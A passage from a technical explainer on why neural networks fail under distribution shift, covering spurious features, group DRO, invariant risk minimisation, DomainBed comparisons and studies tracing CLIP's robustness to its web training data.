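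This explanation works only if the stable feature, here the shadow, does not fully determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that networks also rely on spurious features when the stable one is sufficient. In their standard example, a network must tell cows from camels. The animal's shape is enough to distinguish them, but most of the cows in training stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, and the network's accuracy drops when the backgrounds are swapped.

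One answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Shah and colleagues (2020) argue that a network trained this way can ignore a complex feature that predicts the label perfectly if a simpler one does too. For example, one measurement might separate the classes at a single threshold, while along another the classes alternate in five bands. Either measurement is enough to predict the label, but a network that has learned only the threshold will fail if the first measurement stops being informative.

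Simplicity bias could explain why the COVID-19 detectors relied on a marker, since a marker in a fixed place is probably easier to learn than the varied signs of disease in a lung. But the marker was also the more reliable predictor in those data, so ERM would have favoured it even without simplicity bias. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The same ambiguity affects texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people nearly always named the shape. Texture may be simpler to learn because a small patch is enough to recognise it, but it also predicts the label well in ordinary photographs. The bias varies between networks. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that an image model with 22 billion parameters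 usually named the shape, though less often than people do.

### Why gradient descent uses a cue it does not need

Nagarajan and colleagues show that a network can rely on a spurious feature even when the stable one is just as simple and more reliable. Let $y=1$ for a cow and $y=-1$ for a camel. The shape feature $x_1$ always equals $y$. The background feature $x_2$ equals $y$ in 90% of the training pictures and $-y$ in the rest. The classifier computes $h=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and labels the picture a cow if $h$ is positive. It would classify every picture correctly with $w_2=0$ and any positive $w_1$.

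With the loss $e^{-yh}$, which is large for wrong answers and shrinks as right answers become more confident, the average training loss is

$$L=0.9\,e^{-(w_1+w_2)}+0.1\,e^{-(w_1-w_2)}.$$

Both weights start at zero, where every picture has the same loss and therefore the same influence. Following the slope of $L$ initially increases $w_1$ at a rate of $0.9+0.1=1$ and $w_2$ at a rate of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The background's weight grows almost as fast as the shape's because the background agrees with the label in most pictures.

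Later, the loss on the common pictures shrinks and the rare ones count for more, which stops $w_2$ from growing. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

$$w_1+w_2=\ln(1+1.8t),\qquad w_1-w_2=\ln(1+0.2t).$$

At $t=10$, the shape weight is 2.02 and the background weight is 0.92, or 46% as large. At $t=1{,}000$, they are 6.40 and 1.10, a ratio of 17%. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, they are 13.3 and 1.10, a ratio of 8%. The background weight never disappears, but it matters less as the shape weight grows. This growth is logarithmic, so training a thousand times longer only halves the ratio.

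This classifier still recognises a cow on sand, because $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$. At $t=1{,}000$, it would fail only if the background signal were about six times as strong as in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in neural networks. They started with a balanced dataset and copied the pictures in which the cue matched the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The networks relied more on the cue, even though the copies added no new pictures.

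Even unlimited training might not stop the classifier from using the background. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give $yh\ge 1$ for every training picture. Suppose that one cow on grass is partly hidden, so its shape feature is only 0.2. A classifier that uses only shape needs $w_1=5$ to reach the margin for this cow. If it also uses the background, $w_1=1.67$ and $w_2=0.67$ are enough, because $0.2\times1.67+0.67=1$ for the hidden cow and $1.67-0.67=1$ for a clearly visible cow on sand. The combined size of the weights, $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, is then 1.8 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. If a similarly hidden cow appears on sand, $h=0.2\times1.67-0.67=-0.33$, and the classifier labels it a camel.

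The larger group contained the hard case, which is likely in practice because a larger group has more chances to include unusual members. Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures needed larger weights as the training set grew. They suspect, but do not prove, that rare, hard examples are the reason. Their theorems cover only linear classifiers, but they saw similar failures in neural networks. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added line whose colour matched the class. It lost at least 10% accuracy on new pictures in which the colour no longer matched.

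### Equal test scores, different rules

Sometimes the training data favour neither the shortcut nor the intended rule, and chance determines which one the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification. The random seed is the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Models that differ only in this seed can have equal test scores and still perform differently under distribution shift.

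DeGrave and colleagues' repeated training runs fit this description. The standard deviation of the AUC across runs was at most 0.006 on pictures from the training dataset, but 0.04 to 0.05 on the other dataset. The runs also split the data differently, so the seed was not the only source of variation. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually made and audited hundreds of models, because randomness in training can produce a range of models from the same instructions.

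Underspecification may also explain part of the wide spread of scores at the new hospital in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. The spread remained after averaging over training runs, so the random seed cannot fully explain it. Networks with different designs or training settings must also have learned different rules that scored similarly on the held-out test.

### Features unrelated to the label

All these explanations involve a cue that predicts the label in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn features that do not predict the label at all, and that this makes them perform worse under distribution shift.

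Networks learn cues that fail elsewhere because of how a typical artificial neuron works. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active when its sum is positive, and a training example changes the weights of active neurons only. During training, each neuron tends to become active mostly for one class.

Suppose that a neuron is active for 95% of cows and 5% of camels, and that the two are equally common. The brightness of the sky averages 0.5 for both, so it says nothing about the animal. Cows push the neuron's weight on brightness up, and camels push it down. Early in training, the average push is proportional to

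$$0.5\times0.95\times0.5-0.5\times0.05\times0.5=0.225.$$

The weight grows even though brightness is useless for the task. In a linear network, every neuron passes on its sum whether it is positive or negative, so 0.95 and 0.05 both become 1 and the pushes cancel.

The extra weight does little harm while the sky stays the same. Suppose a cow's shape adds 1 to the neuron's sum and the sky adds 0.8. If a shift changes the sky's contribution to −0.8, the sum falls from 1.8 to 0.2. A slightly larger shift would make the neuron output zero, and the network would lose the information about shape as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can reach almost no loss on the training distribution and still have a substantial loss after such a shift. The proof assumes a severe shift that reverses the sign of every irrelevant feature.

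They also ran an experiment on real images. They took CLIP and other pretrained networks that cope well with shift, and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the numbers the originals computed for each image. The new networks did about as well as the originals in-distribution, but on the shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because any such correlations in the original's numbers should affect both networks.

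This argument is weaker than the proof. The new networks had to match the originals only on the training pictures, and many rules could do that. Some of those rules might use a background that happens to correlate with the right numbers in those pictures. Underspecification or an ordinary shortcut could therefore produce the same gap.

The explanations also differ on an experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, who tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was green, a network lost at least 20% accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Feature contamination would predict some loss even without that correlation. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to remove the correlation and keep the tint.

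### Spurious for which use?

Arguably, a cue is spurious only relative to a set of distributions. Nagarajan and colleagues define spurious features this way. For a given set, they find the classifier whose worst error on any of the distributions is lowest, and they call the features it does not use spurious. If the set contains only hospitals where the link between scanner and disease is the same, the scanner can be a legitimate feature.

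In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave similarly says that a model might infer from an X-ray that the patient is old and raise the probability of COVID-19 accordingly. "The shortcut is not wrong per se," he says, but a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might then count age twice.

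A network that relies on cues of this kind can also pass a test at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from the other dataset. Zech and colleagues describe a cue that could work almost everywhere and still be useless. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could then miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet been treated.

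The objection is correct that whether a cue is spurious depends on what the model is for, but this does not justify the pneumonia detector's reliance on the hospital. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and knowing the hospital does not help because it is the same for all of them. For that purpose, the relevant AUC was 0.805, not 0.931, even with no distribution shift.

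### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Language models also learn shortcuts. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites Yuan and colleagues (2024), who found that language models relied on cues such as shared words, negation and the position of text. Such cues are harder to list in advance than the marks on an X-ray. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore uses one language model to read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that a text classifier might be using. Each pattern comes with a small program that checks texts for it. A second model then edits texts to test whether the classifier relies on the pattern, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers.

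The cue can be grammatical. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models relied on links between sentence structure and topic, and did worse when a familiar structure appeared with a different topic. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama-4, because outsiders cannot confirm that the models' training data contained these links. The study did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

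*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 kinds of misleading correlation. Even the best models of the time often relied on these correlations. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with kinds of correlation that were not in that training, but lowered their overall performance. We would expect this drop if many of the cues usually point to the right answer, as the hospital did in the pneumonia data.

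## Do training methods designed for distribution shift work?

Training methods designed for distribution shift can work well when developers know which spurious feature to guard against, but otherwise they have rarely beaten ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) by much. One family minimises the loss on the part of the training data where the model does worst. Another is designed to find a single rule that is optimal in several settings, and a third trains the network to represent data from different sources in similar ways.

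### Protecting the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on new land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these pictures correctly but misclassifies every picture in the two smallest groups.

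A network trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy in the group where it did worst was 60.0%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ in group $g$. This also protects against any change in the proportions of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by a number that grows exponentially with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, an update of each with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. The next changes to the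 network then depend mostly on the second group.

This objective alone was not enough, because a large network can fit every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves no training loss to reduce in any group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

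Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameters. With the penalty, ERM lost accuracy on the small groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. Networks overfit small groups more easily, so the researchers also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

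After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ERM to 93.5% with group DRO. Giving every group equal weight, a form of importance weighting, achieved 88.0% in the worst group. But equal weighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% for equal weighting, 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

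Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already have identified the spurious feature. It also protects only against changes in the mixture of training groups, so its objective doesn't cover a waterbird against a background absent from training, such as a car park.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with ERM, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives their results in per cent. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups based on the identities that the comments mention.

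| | ERM | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The new layer could only reweight existing features, so the ERM network must already have learned to recognise the birds. In a separate test that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the same birds stood on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

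These networks had trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the useful features may have come from there. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pairs of images, one above the other. The upper image was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label, and the lower one was harder to classify. When the two images disagreed, the networks' predictions matched the upper one every time. Yet a new last layer could classify the lower image well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, though not reliably if it showed a car or truck. Simplicity bias can therefore make a network ignore a feature it has learned, and in harder cases it may prevent the network from learning the feature properly.

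The last layer also explains only part of the preference for texture over shape. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of the pictures by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

### One rule for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, and a record of which environment each example came from. Developers do not have to name the spurious feature.

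The idea comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when other variables are changed but the outcome's own mechanism is not. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each set of variables predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, then keeps the variables that appear in all the sets that pass. This is impractical for images, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables and individual pixels are not meaningful causes.

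Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the variables as well. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

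The condition means that no environment would be better off with a classifier of its own on top of the same features.

To put one of their examples in concrete terms, let $Y$ be a river's flow, $X_1$ the rainfall upstream and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge downstream, each measured relative to its average. The flow equals the rainfall plus random variation with variance $\sigma^2$, and the gauge shows the flow plus an error with variance 1. The best prediction from both is

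$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one valley and 20 in another, the best weight for rainfall is 0.09 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so no single pair of weights is optimal in both. With rainfall alone, the best weight is 1 in both valleys, so IRM drops the gauge. A jammed gauge doesn't affect this rule, but the rule is far less accurate while the gauge works. Its mean squared error in the first valley is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both.

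The full problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise an approximation:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the prediction itself, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. If moving $w$ slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the prediction is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

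*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its training method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape can reach only 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a network that saw the digits in grey scored close to that, at 73.0%.

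Group DRO would not solve this problem if it treated the two environments as its groups. The colour rule is right at least 80% of the time in both, so it beats the shape rule even in the environment where it is less accurate. Group DRO would need groups defined by both colour and label, as in Waterbirds.

### Where IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have one that varies by environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM with linear predictors finds the right rule when the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features.

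For example, suppose pictures of cows and camels come from two countries. In the first, grass scores an average of 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and blue sky scores 1 and −1. In the second, the grass and sky figures are swapped. Neither score has the same relation to the label in both countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in each. If the random variation is also the same, IRM's criterion does not rule out using the sum, which would fail in a country where cows stand on sand under grey skies. If grass were the only feature that varied, two countries would be enough to rule it out.

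Image benchmarks often have only a few environments, while images have many features that could vary. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for non-linear mixtures, a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the right rule on the training distribution, yet act like the ERM solution in environments far from the training ones. The penalty does not detect this because it is computed only on training data. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not how often training finds them.

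### Making sources look alike

Feature alignment methods train a network so that its features have the same distribution in every source, or domain. In general form, they minimise

$$\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{e,e'}d\big(P_e(\Phi(x)),\,P_{e'}(\Phi(x))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two distributions of features. CORAL compares how the features vary together, while MMD compares the distributions more fully. DANN uses a second network that tries to guess the domain from the features, and trains the first network to make it fail. If the second network cannot tell one hospital's X-rays from another's, the classifier cannot use the hospital as a clue.

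Aligning features across domains can cause errors because useful features can also differ between domains. In the pneumonia data, the pneumonia rate was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. With perfectly aligned features, a classifier would flag the same share of patients at both hospitals, so its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Aligning the features separately within each class avoids this problem. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this also fails if the make-up of a class changes, for example if one environment has more 3s among its low digits.

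### Choosing a model without the test data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine baseline algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions, using a testbed called DomainBed. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the state of the art on every dataset.

Differences between methods can be small, as they are on VLCS, one of these datasets. It contains photographs from four sources, and each model is trained on three and tested on the fourth. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies of 77.5% for ERM, 76.7% for group DRO, 78.5% for IRM, 78.6% for DANN and 78.8% for CORAL. ERM's accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 97.7% depending on the test source, so the choice of source mattered far more than the choice among these methods.

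Every method has settings to choose, such as $\lambda$ or the length of training. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. Those data come from the training domains and contain the same spurious correlations. On Colored MNIST, this procedure would select the ERM network (87.4%) over the IRM network (70.8%), although the ERM network scores 17.1% in the test environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise reports that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test domain, and attributes much of the problem to spurious correlations in the validation data.

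Choosing settings by accuracy in the test domain avoids this, but it uses labelled data that developers are not supposed to have. It can also favour methods with more settings to adjust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a way to select a model.

The successes on Waterbirds depend on validation data with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods for spurious correlations use such data to choose their settings, even those that train without group labels. The developers therefore know which groups matter and have examples of each. DomainBed's main comparison is harder because the developers know only which source each picture came from.

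### Different methods for different shifts

Ye and colleagues argue that ERM is also hard to beat because most methods help with only one of two kinds of shift. These are diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, and correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes. They compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's margin of error, and lost a point for each on which it trailed ERM by more than that margin.

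No method had a positive total for both kinds of shift. MMD, RSC (which hides the features a network relies on most) and SagNet (which discourages reliance on image style) had positive totals under diversity shift and negative ones under correlation shift. The reverse was true of group DRO and VREx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in loss between environments.

The accuracies behind these totals support the explanation only modestly. Under diversity shift, MMD had a total of two points, but its average accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 70.5% for ERM. VREx's positive total under correlation shift came entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 56.3% and ERM's was 29.9%. On the two more realistic datasets, its accuracy was within a percentage point of ERM's. Ye and colleagues also used test data to select the models for Colored MNIST, so a developer without such data might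 not get the same benefit.

The network and the rest of the set-up can matter more than the method. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, all 16 methods scored between 91.2% and 95.5% on the tumour dataset Camelyon17. ERM scored 94.7%, compared with 70.3% at the new hospital in *WILDS*. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the gap has no single clear cause.

### The comparison since 2024

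In a 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues wrote that no algorithm had brought large improvements across all kinds of shift. In 2026, Dimitriadis and colleagues restated DomainBed's conclusion about ERM, but their own experiments used tabular data and changed the type of model while keeping an ordinary training objective. When the training data had gaps, a model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular program that combines many decision trees. The difference was statistically significant, but the test covered only diversity shift.

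None of these studies tests whether a specialised method beats well-tuned ERM on the large pretrained networks of 2025 and 2026. Most of the image comparisons used much smaller networks, versions of ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

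## Does training on much larger and more varied data solve the problem?

Image models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web lose much less accuracy on new data than earlier models did. Much of this gain comes from the web containing the same kinds of pictures as the tests, which makes the tests less OOD for these models than for earlier ones. When researchers removed a whole style of picture from the training data, accuracy on that style fell by more than half.

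### How CLIP classifies pictures

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text matched any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs of a picture and its accompanying text. Training makes the two lists more similar for each real pair and less similar for every mismatched pair. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

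An ordinary classifier can choose only among the classes it was trained on. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the picture with each text. If $I(x)$ is the list for picture $x$ and $T_k$ the list for the text of class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(I(x),T_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\cos(I(x),T_j)\big)},$$

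where $s$ is a scale learned in training, with a maximum of 100. Suppose that $s$ is 100 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat". The odds of a dog are then $e^3$ to 1, or about 95%. This is zero-shot classification, meaning that CLIP needs no labelled examples from the task.

The best CLIP model had the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a web page about the model, compares the two on other test sets (accuracy in per cent):

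| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences in the other rows roughly measure CLIP's effective robustness. They are 35 percentage points on sketches, 40 on ObjectNet and 51 on renditions, whereas the best earlier methods had gained one or two points on natural shifts. Giving CLIP the class names used by ObjectNet's makers accounted for only 2.3 points of the ObjectNet gain.

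CLIP was not trained to classify ImageNet pictures, so it could not learn shortcuts that work only on ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues cautioned that it could still use spurious features that web pictures share with the test sets. They also did not determine which of CLIP's many differences from earlier models made it robust.

### Tracing the gain to the training data

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. These were the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures it contained, the use of text in training, the wording of the class texts, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match real image-text pairs and separate mismatched ones.

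"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out dataset size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness. Earlier studies had found that more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line relating accuracy on the standard test set to accuracy on shifted ones. To test the effect of text, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained some models on these captions and others on the class labels of the same pictures. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

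They also tried the reverse, removing most of the text from a dataset that does make CLIP models robust, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. They first trained a network on the pictures alone to match altered copies of the same picture, then trained it to predict ImageNet classes, using class names that appeared in the captions as labels. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

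Changing the wording of the class texts raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no benefit. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of the robustness. Text helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied pictures without paying people to label them.

The experiments compared whole datasets, so they do not identify which property of the data matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

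### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

Sketches are OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 3.1% of the pictures in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches least like its training data and up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in that data.

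To find out how much CLIP depended on such pictures, the researchers removed them and trained new models. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still well above the 14% or so expected of a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP thus kept about 85% of its advantage over such a model. A similar removal for renditions lowered accuracy on them from 72.9% to 69.5%.

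Several of the same researchers then removed a whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to distinguish natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions, such as paintings, sketches and graphics with simplified textures. They used it to select 57 million natural images from LAION, and to remove pictures of the wrong style from the test sets. They then trained CLIP models on three datasets of equal size (average accuracy in per cent):

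| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The model trained without renditions was only 45% as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random LAION pictures. Adding renditions to the training set restored the accuracy, so the drop was not caused by the removal of other pictures by the filter. For most rendition test sets, the relative accuracy was about the same whether the training set had 4 million pictures or 57 million. This suggests that collecting more photographs alone would not close the gap.

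The two studies reached different results because they removed different images from the training data. Deleting the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog may leave sketches of cats and cars, from which a model can still learn what sketches look like. The training data in the 2023 study still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or around 11 million pictures. The measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. Much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends on having seen other renditions, but these don't have to be near copies of the test pictures.

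The 2024 paper also claims that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", which goes too far. A score of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from natural images carried over. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which contain natural images, the model trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Its robustness on these three sets may still come from web photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, which this experiment did not remove.

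### How accuracy depends on frequency

A concept can also be present in the training data but rare. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found that a model's accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of times $n$ that the concept appears in pretraining, the initial training on general data:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} n.$$

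Suppose $b$ is 10 percentage points. If a concept has 1,000 examples, adding 9,000 more raises accuracy on it by ten points, but the next ten points take another 90,000. Doubling the whole dataset doubles $n$ for every concept and raises accuracy on each by only three points. Developers who want better accuracy on a rare concept would therefore do better to look for examples of it than to enlarge the whole dataset.

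The main results from Udandarao and colleagues leave out concepts that never appear in pretraining. In a separate check, they found that average accuracy was significantly lower on these concepts than on those that do appear. This pattern alone does not prove that frequency causes the difference, since common objects might also be easier to recognise. The experiment with renditions is stronger evidence about the cause, because the researchers controlled how many renditions the model saw.

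CLIP can do poorly even on a simple task if its pretraining data cover that task badly. OpenAI gives the example of handwritten digits, of which CLIP classified 88% correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of such digits scored 92.5%.

### Tests that only look out of distribution

Examples from a held-out category can still fall within the range that the training data covers. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, using models that predict properties of materials, such as their energy. In some tests, they removed every material containing a given element from the training data and used those materials for testing. In others, they held out a whole row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal structure.

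These rules are heuristics that assume a material with a new element or structure is unlike the training data. To check this assumption, the researchers compared the numerical features of the test and training materials. In most tests, the held-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, and the models predicted them well. In the tests with poor results, most of the materials lay outside those regions.

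Larger training sets improved predictions for materials inside the region covered by the training data, but outside it they helped little and sometimes made predictions worse. If researchers average over many heuristic tests, most of which are easy, they will overestimate how well models generalise and how much they gain from training on more data or for longer.

### Pictures unlike those on the web

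*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for models trained on web pictures. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to ImageNet pictures, but the web contains many blurred and noisy pictures. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web, each at five levels of strength. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers. The test has 16 broad classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

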